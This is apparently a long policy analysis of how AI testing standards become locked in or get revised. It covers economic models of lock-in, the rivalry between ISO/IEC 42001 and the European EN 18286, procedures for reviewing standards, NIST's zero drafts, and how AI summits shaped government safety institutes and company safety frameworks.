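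Early chance events can therefore affect which method wins. If the two methods start out even, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the first five institutes all happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 69%.

Lock-in can also take a long time. If two methods start level, it would take 169 adopters on average for one to get 13 ahead (assuming that institutes follow their own preference in a tie). The Network has only ten members, so with these numbers it could never become locked in by this route. But if each earlier adopter were worth 2 instead of 0.5, perhaps because everyone could run the same software, a lead of four would be enough, and the chance of that happening within the first ten adopters is about 45%. Whether a small group gets locked in therefore depends heavily on how much its members gain from using the same method.

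The method that wins may be the worse one, even if all institutes have the same preferences. Suppose method A is worth 10 to an institute plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while method B is worth 8 plus 0.5 for each. The first institute picks A, and so does every institute after it. After 20 adopters, A is worth 12 to the next institute. If those 20 had picked B, B would have been worth 18. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, explains that nobody corrects this because each adopter takes the best option available at the time and has no reason to put up with B while it is still undeveloped.

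Small subsidies for a rival don't help once a technology has won. At a lead of 20, an institute that prefers B still gains 4 by choosing A, so a grant of 3 for using B would not change its choice. The grant needed to do so would rise by 0.5 with every new adopter of A. A very large grant would work, but Arthur warned that it could drive out A, leaving everyone with B whether or not B was better.

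Unlike the adopters in the model, real institutes can wait, negotiate and change their minds. Ten institutes that meet regularly can agree to change their method on the same day, so none risks being the only one to switch. In this respect, the danger of lock-in is smaller than in the model. But the model also leaves out expectations about what others will choose, which Arthur found can make lock-in worse. An institute that expects everyone to end up with A has a reason to choose A immediately, even if A has no lead yet.

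### The keyboard and its critics

The QWERTY keyboard is a well-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged its keys in 1873 to stop the metal bars of his typewriter from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines that typists could use, and the layout survived long after the bars had gone. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that a layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s was much better, and that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. But machines with Dvorak's layout were hard to find because few people had learned it, and this scarcity kept others from learning it.

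According to EH.Net's *Path Dependence*, David named three conditions that make lock-in likely: the parts of a system have to fit together, users have to benefit from sharing one system, and their investment has to be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three, since a company that changes the width of its track can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. AI tests meet the first two, since tasks, software and scoring rules have to fit together and institutes benefit from comparable results. They meet the third less fully, because an institute can rewrite a program far more cheaply than a railway can move its rails.

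Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to David in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The most favourable test came from the US Navy, where Dvorak was an expert on such studies during the Second World War. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on his layout improved less than typists who got more practice on QWERTY. If QWERTY is about as good as the alternative, its survival is not evidence of failure.

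In a later article, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three situations that people often confuse:

- An early choice lasts and does no harm, as when institutes pick one of two equally good file formats.
- An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- People choose or keep an inferior option even though they know of a better one that is worth the cost and that they could feasibly adopt.

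They accept that the first two are common. But they argue that only the last is a failure someone could have prevented or corrected, and that it has few convincing examples. When a known improvement is large, somebody usually finds a way to profit from organising the switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis set a useful but very demanding standard of proof. They count the cost of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching. If thousands of users would all be better off with a new test but can't organise the change at a reasonable cost, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that no feasible improvement exists. Almost any failure to switch could count as efficient under that reasoning.

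To show harmful lock-in in an AI test, a researcher would need four kinds of evidence:

1. Independent trials in which another test measures the same thing better.
2. An estimate of what switching would cost, including lost comparability with old results, that is lower than the benefit.
3. Proof that the users knew about the alternative and had a workable way to move to it.
4. Records, such as committee minutes, showing that they stayed because of switching costs or because each was waiting for the others.

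Nobody seems to have assembled all four for an AI standard. The evidence from keyboards doesn't settle the question either, because standards committees are not markets. *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) found no empirical support for claims of harmful lock-in in private markets but acknowledged that less is known about other settings. A committee can move all its members to a new text with one vote, whereas no single typist or typewriter company could switch everyone to a new keyboard. But nobody gets rich by persuading a committee to replace its standard, so a bad standard may attract fewer challengers than a bad product.

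### What switching would cost in AI standards

Certificates are the most familiar source of switching costs. To get one, a company trains staff, writes procedures and pays an outside auditor to confirm that it meets the standard. Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. A company that moves to another standard has to compare it with the old one, meet any additional requirements and probably pay for another audit. The auditors need retraining too. Certification firms that sit on the committee revising an established standard have a reason to defend it, because they earn money from audits and courses.

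These costs are real, but there is only weak evidence that they stop anyone from switching. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS predicted that most organisations could "adapt rather than rebuild" when Europe introduced a second management standard for AI. However, the prediction was based on a draft, and the cost for a small company could still be considerable.

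Standards that cite each other create a different kind of burden, mainly for committees. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft of the quality management standard, describes how the AI Act standards depend on one another. The datasets standard relies on the bias standard for some of its requirements. The quality management standard refers readers to the trustworthiness standard for ways to test accuracy, which in turn draws on a standard for evaluating language software. If JTC 21 replaced its method for measuring bias, it would have to check whether the datasets standard still made sense, and the Commission might have to assess both again.

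Even renumbering a draft standard can make references to it wrong. The enquiry draft cited prEN 18229-2 for accuracy tests, but by July 2026 JTC 21 was using that number for a text on transparency. An editor can easily correct one such reference, but correcting a requirement that several published standards share takes longer, because each standard may need its own enquiry. There is good evidence that these links exist, but no evidence yet that they have blocked a change, since the Commission has cited only one of the standards.

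National standards bodies face a stricter constraint. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members must publish it unaltered as a national standard, according to JTC 21's draft standard on risk management. They must also withdraw any conflicting national standard. NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the Irish edition of the AI management standard, gives buyers a source for the withdrawal dates. The duty extends beyond the EU because CEN's 34 national members include the British one.

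A country that thought a European bias test was too weak couldn't replace it with a stricter national standard. It would have to persuade enough other members to revise the European text. This is the best-documented of the lock-in mechanisms because it is a written rule. The rule binds standards bodies but leaves companies free to use a better test. It also spares companies from having to satisfy 34 different standards. It would cause harmful lock-in only if the European text were inferior and the members couldn't agree to fix it.

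The AI Act gives some companies a reason not to change their products. High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Different rules apply to systems for public authorities. A company that sold CV-sorting software before December 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements, but might lose the exemption by rebuilding it to be more accurate. Legislators probably intended to spare companies the cost of changing old products, but the exemption could also keep some of the worst ones in use for longer.

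### Shared software and data

Shared software makes it easier for an institute to join a group of testers and harder to leave. An institute that switches software has to rewrite its tasks and scoring programs, then run the same models again to find out whether any change in the results comes from the models or the software.

For the Network's hacking tests of July 2025, this would mean having two models attempt each of 119 tasks ten times, for a total of 2,380 attempts. At the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, they would use about 6 billion tokens, although they would often stop earlier. A well-funded institute could afford this, but a small one might keep the old software. The cost is lower if the software is open source, like Inspect, the UK institute's testing tool, because anyone can study how it works and write a program to convert old tasks.

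Translated datasets are harder to replace. For their exercise on fraud and leaks, the Network's members translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into eight languages, more than 2,300 items in total. If they replaced all the tasks, they would have to start the translation again in every language, including Telugu and Kiswahili. They would be tempted to reuse the old set, even if it had become too easy for newer models or had appeared in their training data.

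So far, though, the Network's record is evidence against lock-in. The members moved from academic questions to unsafe conversations and then to agents in less than a year, and they changed the models and most of the tasks each time. They kept using people to check the judge models' marks, but that choice seems to have lasted because it was a good one, since the judges kept making mistakes. Three exercises are too few to show what will happen once the members have a long series of results to protect.

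### ISO/IEC 42001 and its European rival

The best available test case for lock-in in AI standards is ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can meet the standard without showing that any particular AI system is accurate or safe.

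ISO/IEC 42001 had most of the advantages that lead to lock-in. It came first, auditors could certify companies against it, and it followed a structure that many companies already knew from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic did so two months later. WTO rules also favour international standards where they are suitable. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so accepting the international text could have saved Europe a lot of work.

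The European Commission decided that it couldn't. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard didn't fully match the Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later gave two reasons: the standard and the Act had different concepts of risk, and their management systems had different objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. For a company that sells CV-sorting software, losing its biggest customer is a risk. Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the relevant risk is that a qualified applicant loses a job because the software is biased. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess how their systems affect people, but its overall aim is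 to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives, according to the Estonian standards body's description (EVS, 2026).

JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, which became EN 18286. The enquiry draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so a provider could satisfy its customers without meeting that definition. A note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect.

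JTC 21 did not abandon the international standard, however.

| Date | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Published internationally | |
| May 2024 | AI Office indicates that it doesn't fully match the AI Act | |
| February 2025 | Project to adopt it in Europe begins | |
| October 2025 | | Draft ready for public enquiry |
| March 2026 | Becomes a European standard | |
| July 2026 | | Adopted |
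| October 2026 | | Cited in the Official Journal |

The project to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard began on 10 February 2025, according to DIN (2025), about nine months after the AI Office's warning. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates the European version to 18 March 2026, four months before JTC 21's own standard. Working Group 2 was responsible for both standards (DIN, 2026). The European version makes no technical changes to the international one, and BSI offers refunds to customers who already had the international version and bought the European one by mistake (*BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026).

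Europe now has two management standards for AI, and neither has replaced the other. The older one does not give a company the presumption of conformity, and EVS lists no EU law that the standard supports. But because it is now a European standard, it has the same protection from conflicting national standards as any other.

### Does the case refute lock-in?

The case shows that the first standard published does not always win. ISO/IEC 42001 was first by more than two and a half years, but the Commission still rejected it for this purpose, and JTC 21 wrote an alternative.

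This case is weaker evidence against lock-in in general, because the Commission acted early. The AI Office gave its warning only five months after publication, when few companies could have been certified. In Arthur's terms, the standard had not yet built up much of a lead. If the Commission had waited until thousands of companies held certificates, it would have faced much more pressure to accept the international text with a few additions.

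The Commission also had a tool that most supporters of a new standard lack, the presumption of conformity, which makes EN 18286 valuable to a provider even if nobody else uses it. The presumption works like the very large subsidy in Arthur's model, which can overcome a lead that a small subsidy can't. Because the Commission alone decides which standards to cite, it did not have to persuade the existing users of ISO/IEC 42001 to switch together.

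Even with these advantages, 29 months passed between the AI Office's warning and a cited alternative. A government institute that wanted to replace a popular benchmark could not offer the legal benefit or decide for everyone, so the case is a poor guide to how easily the Network could change its methods.

It's also too early to know whether users will switch. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and companies that sell only outside the EU have no legal reason to use EN 18286. If most European providers drop their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, lock-in was weak. If they pay for both because customers keep asking for the older certificate, lock-in is a plausible explanation. But those customers may value what the certificate covers, so a researcher would have to ask them why they want it.

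### How much of the older text survives

Much of the enquiry draft of EN 18286 comes from ISO. The section on management systems defines 30 terms. JTC 21 took 16 of the definitions, sometimes with changes, from the text that ISO supplies for all its management standards, and another eight from other international standards and guides. The clauses on leadership, planning, support and performance evaluation also follow the usual ISO order.

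Most of this comes from the common text that ISO/IEC 42001 also uses, not from ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. The draft's tables matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001 are nearly identical. They show no counterpart in either older standard to the clause on a strategy for complying with the law, or to the chapter on operation and control, which covers changes to AI systems, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. JTC 21 did most of its new work where the AI Act required something that ISO's structure didn't provide.

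The European draft borrows at least one passage directly from ISO/IEC 42001, on how staff can report concerns in confidence. This passage is optional in the draft.

Small traces suggest that JTC 21 started from ISO's structure and rewrote it. Both tables still give clause 4.2 ISO's heading about the needs and expectations of interested parties, although the draft itself calls that clause "Identifying regulatory requirements". ISO's common text says that an organisation "shall" continually improve its management system. The draft keeps almost the whole sentence but says that the provider "should" do so. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in standards, while "should" marks only a recommendation. A reader who knew the ISO sentence could easily miss that continual improvement was no longer required.

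Reusing so much text could be a sign of deeper lock-in. Companies, auditors and committee experts have spent decades learning ISO's way of describing management, so a standard with a completely different structure would have been unpopular even if it suited AI better. There is also a good case for reuse. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to international clauses where possible, because this reduces conflicts for companies that work in several countries and helps suppliers release compliance tools sooner.

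The second explanation fits the draft better. JTC 21 kept ISO's definitions of words such as "competence" and "effectiveness", where new ones would have added nothing, and changed those of "quality" and "requirement", where the old meanings conflicted with its purpose. If the difficulty of switching had determined the text, JTC 21 would probably have kept the inconvenient definitions too. The draft can't show whether a structure designed for AI from the start would have worked better, because nobody wrote one to compare it with.

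EN 18286 now has the advantages that ISO/IEC 42001 once had, and it also gives providers who follow it a legal presumption of conformity. Providers will train staff on it, and JTC 21 is designing the remaining AI Act standards to work with it. The Commission can still end the presumption by withdrawing the standard's reference from the Official Journal. But every provider that relied on the presumption would then lose it, so withdrawing the reference in 2030 would be much harder for the Commission than rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 was in 2024.

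## Revision: when to fix a method and how to change it

The European Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 fairly easily because few companies relied on it yet, but for the same reason the Commission had little evidence of how the standard worked in practice. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but don't know what problems it will cause. Collingridge mentioned an early British commission on the motor car that thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Once people know the problems, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

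Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast well enough to escape the dilemma. He recommended decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. A committee writing an AI test will find this advice difficult to follow, because it learns most about the test's faults once people are using the test, and each new user makes the test harder to change.

### The arguments for acting now and for waiting

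Some people want standards soon because companies need to know what the law requires. Amid rumours of a delay to the AI Act, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act applied. The newsletter by adamleonsmith gives an example from the EU's radio equipment rules. Until harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity requirements arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments. With the standards, they could assess their own products.

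Others want results they can compare. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) points out that the many existing templates for describing AI models and data don't match, so the descriptions are hard to compare. People NIST consulted also wanted standards quickly, to prevent governments and companies from adopting conflicting rules.

In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST proposed standardising terms and the process of choosing a test, and leaving test methods for later. It avoided specific or technical detail because the field was developing too fast. Evaluators usually can't prove how a large model will behave, so they have to rely on probabilities, and their results go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.

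A different argument for waiting is that companies, auditors and regulators discover what a vague requirement means by trying to apply it, and settling the details too early would cut this learning short. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument while accepting that legal uncertainty makes companies hesitate to invest and that requirements should eventually become certain. The AI Act provides for this kind of learning by requiring member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the Act should first serve as a framework for learning, because methods for assessing AI risks are still immature.

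NIST's compromise makes sense for the parts of a test that become outdated slowly, such as definitions and reporting rules. Tasks and token limits become outdated much faster. But common definitions don't make two scores comparable if institutes still disagree about whether a refusal counts as a pass. Getting comparable results soon therefore requires institutes to agree on some of the details that are most likely to need changing.

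The argument for waiting also depends on what institutes do in the meantime. If they keep trying out methods, they will probably choose a better one in two years. If they wait for the field to mature, they may know little more than they do now, while developers get used to their own tests.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose an institute can fix a test method now and gain 10 from having comparable results. There is a 40% chance that the method proves wrong, and switching to another would then mean a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is more than the gain, so the institute should wait. If it can make revision easy enough to halve the loss from switching, the expected loss falls to 6, and fixing the method now brings a net gain of 4.

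Acting now is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below one in three when the switching cost is 30, or below two in three when it is 15. An institute that can't do much to improve its first guess may still be able to lower the cost of switching if that guess is wrong.

The example leaves out what the institute could learn by waiting. Suppose a year of trials would show whether the method works, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 7. The institute would adopt the method only if it worked, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. This is slightly better than acting now, even if the method is easy to revise. If the delay reduced the benefit to 6 instead, the expected gain from waiting would be 3.6, and acting now would be better. Easier revision strengthens the case for acting now, but the choice also depends on how quickly the institute can learn whether the method works.

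The example also assumes that somebody notices the mistake. If nobody does, the institute never pays to switch, but people go on trusting systems that passed a bad test. A single figure for the switching cost does not show who pays it. A large developer may get most of the benefit of a common test while small laboratories struggle to pay for the new software. And nobody knows that the chance of error is 40%. Collingridge preferred reversible decisions because of this kind of uncertainty.

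### Reviewing and amending a standard

The official ways of changing a method differ in who can start them and what they can achieve.

| Tool | Who starts it | When | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | The committee, usually on advice from a subgroup or the secretariat | Before the document's "stability date" | Confirmation, amendment, revision or withdrawal |
| Amendment | The committee | When part of the text needs changing | New or altered provisions in the same edition |
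| Formal objection | The European Parliament or a member state | After citation, if the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |
| Common specification | The Commission | If the standards it requested are missing or inadequate | A Commission text with a presumption of conformity |
| Updated guidance | The agency that wrote it | At any time | A new version, with no legal force by itself |

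ISO traditionally required a review within five years of publication for a standard and three years for a Technical Specification. Those intervals were in ISO's own supplement to the Directives. A single edition, announced in May 2026, replaced that supplement in October. Under the new rules, a document should remain unchanged until the end of a given year, called its stability date. Material from Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), explains that the committee must receive a recommendation early enough to decide before that date. The review should consider, among other things, whether the document has become outdated.

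Confirming a text takes the least work because nobody has to write anything, so a committee short of experts may confirm a test that has stopped working. Even a conscientious committee could act too late if it relied on reviews alone. Claude models went from solving about a third of Cybench to nearly all of it in a year, so a review after three years would have come long after the benchmark stopped distinguishing between the strongest models.

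A committee can amend part of a standard without waiting for the review or reopening the rest, for example to correct a scoring rule. National bodies still vote on the amendment, so this saves more drafting time than voting time. ISO has traditionally allowed only two amendments or corrections to an edition before requiring a new one, which spares readers from piecing a test together from many documents.

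Technical Specifications suit immature methods better than full standards do because they are easier to approve and ISO didn't intend them to last. Under ISO's traditional rules, a committee could normally renew one only once, for a total life of about six years, before turning it into a full standard or withdrawing it. With a three-year review interval, the overview of AI testing that ISO published in November 2025 would be due for review in November 2028. The final vote on Singapore's Part 8, a more detailed specification in the same series, could come only two months earlier. Users may therefore get Part 8 just as the committee starts to reconsider the overview.

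### Correcting or replacing a European standard

A formal objection lets governments challenge a harmonised standard from outside the committee. If the bias test in a cited standard failed to detect discrimination against older women, a member state could object that the standard didn't fully meet the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission would then decide whether to keep, limit or withdraw the citation. A charity or researcher who found the fault couldn't start this procedure, but could try to persuade a government or the European Parliament to do so.

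An objection can quickly remove the legal benefit of a bad clause, but the committee still has to write a better one, which may take a long time. According to adamleonsmith, the revision of the European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, and the industry has had to look for other ways to get its products approved. A restriction is often the better remedy, because companies can keep using the sound parts of the standard.

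Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write a replacement itself by adopting common specifications. It can do this only if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards organisations have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that doesn't follow the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time.

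CEN and CENELEC have already missed their deadlines, so for most of the AI Act standards the remaining obstacle is the requirement that no standard be expected within a "reasonable time". The Commission would find that hard to argue while several drafts are at or past the enquiry stage. It would have a stronger case if it had to withdraw a citation and JTC 21 couldn't agree on a replacement.

Common specifications give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that uses another method must show that the method is at least as good. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification, or the part that overlaps. The specification is therefore a stopgap, and some companies may hesitate to rebuild their tests around it. It would also move authority over the design from the committee to officials, who are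 more accountable to the public but have fewer engineers to consult.

### Guidance without a ballot

Government agencies can change their guidance much faster. NIST followed the January 2026 draft on benchmarks with a framework for designing AI evaluations in August, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported. In November, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a system, a subject the Network had left out of its July guide. A committee following the ordinary ISO and IEC stages could hardly have started a project and published a standard in those four months.

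NIST alone decides what to change, so users who want a stable method have no guarantee that the next version will resemble the current one.

The August framework is even more flexible, giving organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations to suit their own aims. A hospital and a bank could both follow it and still have no scores in common, which may be fine for their own purposes but doesn't help a regulator compare their systems.

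*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's January draft describes automated benchmarks as most useful when tasks are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. This suggests that a fixed method is safest for benchmarks with such tasks. Arithmetic questions meet these conditions better than attempts to hack current software, whose weaknesses and defences keep changing.

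### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST announced its zero drafts project, which is meant to give committees a more complete text to start from. It offered four topics and chose two, AI testing and the public documentation of datasets and models. Anyone can comment by email, without joining a standards body. NIST plans to submit the finished drafts to INCITS/AI, the American committee that takes part in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed one as a project, SC 42's members would still have to approve it and could rewrite it.

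NIST published outlines on both topics in 2025 but has so far published only one full draft, on documentation, in July 2026. That draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides one template for datasets and another for models. In the September 2025 outline, NIST had asked reviewers which parts should be compulsory. The draft requires only one field in each template, for information that identifies the dataset or model.

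Six of the eight main fields in the model template are optional, including the one for test results, so a developer could follow the template and publish nothing about how well its model performed or what risks the tests revealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, had praised similar flexibility in the outline, which it said gave relevant information without over-specifying the format. This similarity doesn't prove that the Chamber's comment caused the result, since NIST had leaned towards flexibility from the start.

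Comments had less effect on other points. Reviewers asked for concrete examples, but in the July draft NIST asked what kind they wanted. Both versions leave out complete AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, because NIST considers documentation at that level less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, disagreed. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, and that researchers had already developed several frameworks for describing whole systems.

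NIST also changed how it describes its future role. In the 2025 outline, it expected to have no more influence over the eventual standard than a typical contributor. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects to contribute heavily, though as one of many contributors. The second description seems more realistic, since the organisation that wrote the first draft will know the text better than the other contributors.

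No standards committee appears to have taken up either zero draft. NIST still had to finish the documentation text after comments closed on 16 September 2026, and it had published only the outline of the testing draft by the end of July. In the 2026 presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz left open whether the process would speed up standards at all.

The evidence on speed is discouraging so far. NIST took 16 months from announcement to first full draft, and an SC 42 project can take another three years. The method will save time only if the better starting text saves the committee more than those 16 months. It could still improve the standard by bringing in people who would never have joined a committee, but they will have to rely on others to defend their suggestions once the text reaches SC 42.

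The most useful idea in the documentation draft may be its "profiles". A profile adapts the templates to a particular use, such as medical data, and anyone can write one. It can add fields or make optional fields required, but it can't weaken the basic requirements. A health agency could require test results in its profile without waiting for an international vote on the main document. If that requirement worked badly, the agency could revise its profile and leave the main document unchanged.

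### What fast revision costs

Every change to a test makes it harder to follow progress over time. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test in 2027, and a newer model scores 55% on a harder version in 2028. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the newer model is better. If the testers also run the 2027 model on the harder version and it scores 40%, they know the newer model scores 15 percentage points higher on those tasks. Running both versions for a while preserves the comparison, but it costs more and works only while the older model is available.

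Fast revision can also mean less scrutiny, as with JTC 21's shortened procedure, which skips the formal vote. In the earlier calculation, halving the switching cost made acting now worthwhile because the chance of error stayed at 40%. If less scrutiny raised that chance to 70%, the expected cost would be 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, again more than the benefit of acting now.

Frequent revisions also favour people who can attend every meeting. A charity, for example, may comment once and then miss a later change that reverses its suggestion. Companies may put off buying new testing software if they expect the method to change again within a year.

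A committee can avoid some of these problems by revising different parts of a test at different speeds. It could keep the definitions and reporting rules for several years and put the tasks in a separate annex with numbered versions. It could also agree in advance on when to replace the tasks, for instance once models from three developers solve more than 90% of them. This rule would make it harder for a company to delay a new version because it liked its score on the old one.

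This arrangement works only if the annex gets enough scrutiny too. A small group that can change the tasks without a vote could make a test much easier while leaving the main standard unchanged. The committee could let that group quickly replace tasks that are no longer useful but require a full vote for any change to what the test measures or what counts as a pass.

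## Influence: working groups compared with summits and developers

A few experts who can replace a test's tasks without a vote may influence the test more than the prime ministers who called for it. In this section, an actor's influence on a test means how much the actor changes the version that testers finally run. Estimating it requires asking what the test would have looked like without that actor.

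Actors can make a difference in four ways:

- They can create the body that designs the test, as governments did when they founded their AI institutes.
- They can set that body's agenda, for instance by telling it to look at biological weapons.
- They can write the text, including the tasks and scoring rules.
- They can block the text, or block the test itself by withholding money or access to a model.

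A government that asks for a hacking test has no influence in this sense if the developer was going to run the same test anyway. Credit for a test's existence also can't be divided if the test needed both a government's money and an expert's tasks, because it wouldn't exist without either. But one can still ask who decided a particular feature, such as the test's subject, its pass rule or who gets to run it.

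### From Bletchley to the Network

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Its agenda included "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" but didn't specify which metrics were appropriate.

On the second day, ten of those countries and the EU, but not China, discussed testing with the leaders of AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they gave developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments would ensure that outsiders also evaluated the models, and would "work towards shared methodologies on testing".

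Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute as its contribution. By May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had a safety unit in its AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council. The summit was only part of the reason for these bodies. Britain had set up the taskforce that became its institute months earlier, so it would probably have tested models anyway.

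A summit had more influence on the Network. In Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The possible steps they listed included the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria, where appropriate". The Network first met in San Francisco six months later and ran its first joint test the same month. Without the Seoul agreement, the institutes might have cooperated only in pairs, as the EU and the United States had agreed to do in April.

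The summits also largely determined who would write the shared methods. Nine of the Network's ten members had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing and joined the Seoul statement. Kenya joined later, and Germany and Italy have no seats of their own. China signed the main Bletchley declaration but has never been part of the smaller group.

France's institute also shows the effect of the Seoul statement. France had no such body in July 2024. It launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting the next summit, and LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) describes this as France keeping its Seoul commitment. INESIA is a federation of four existing organisations, with no legal status and a mainly advisory role, but by summer 2025 a French team was running its own variations in the Network's third exercise. The leaders in Seoul had helped create a body that changed a test, though they had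 no part in choosing the variations.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU added more specific requests the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines" through their institutes. They also wanted testing methods that accounted for cultural and linguistic diversity. The Network tested models in ten languages in February 2025 and published its guide in July 2026. Singapore, which helped lead the language tests, might well have proposed them without the ministers' prompting.

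The ministers got less of what they wanted on thresholds. They hoped to have proposals defining when a model's risks become severe before the Paris summit, but the governments adopted no common threshold there. They agreed more easily that institutes should test models than on which results should stop a release.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit with "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, how people use a system, or other factors. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", which may include their own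 governments. They must not develop or release a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The governments had taken up a practice of leading developers and asked others to adopt it. The summit probably made little difference to whether those three companies had a framework, but it seems to have mattered more for others. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. More organisations had joined the commitments by then, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

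To keep the commitments, companies must publish a framework, explain how they chose their thresholds, and give examples of intolerable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. In its framework, Google DeepMind attributed its critical capability levels, the points at which it requires extra precautions, to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Counting only published frameworks would therefore make both companies appear compliant, although neither met the requirement to explain its thresholds.

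It is even harder to find out whether companies followed the frameworks they wrote. An auditor would need to know which tests a company promised for a particular model, when it ran them, and what it did about bad results. The commitments let companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. Companies should still share that information with trusted bodies such as their governments, but outside researchers can't use it to check compliance.

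### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 did much less for testing. In their statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, participants underlined "the need for a global reflection integrating inter alia questions of safety". They neither asked for a particular test nor gave the institutes new work. Britain and the United States refused to sign, and the British government complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

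Five months later the Network ran its most ambitious exercise, with Britain as one of the two leaders. By then, the institutes could evidently decide what to do next without a summit.

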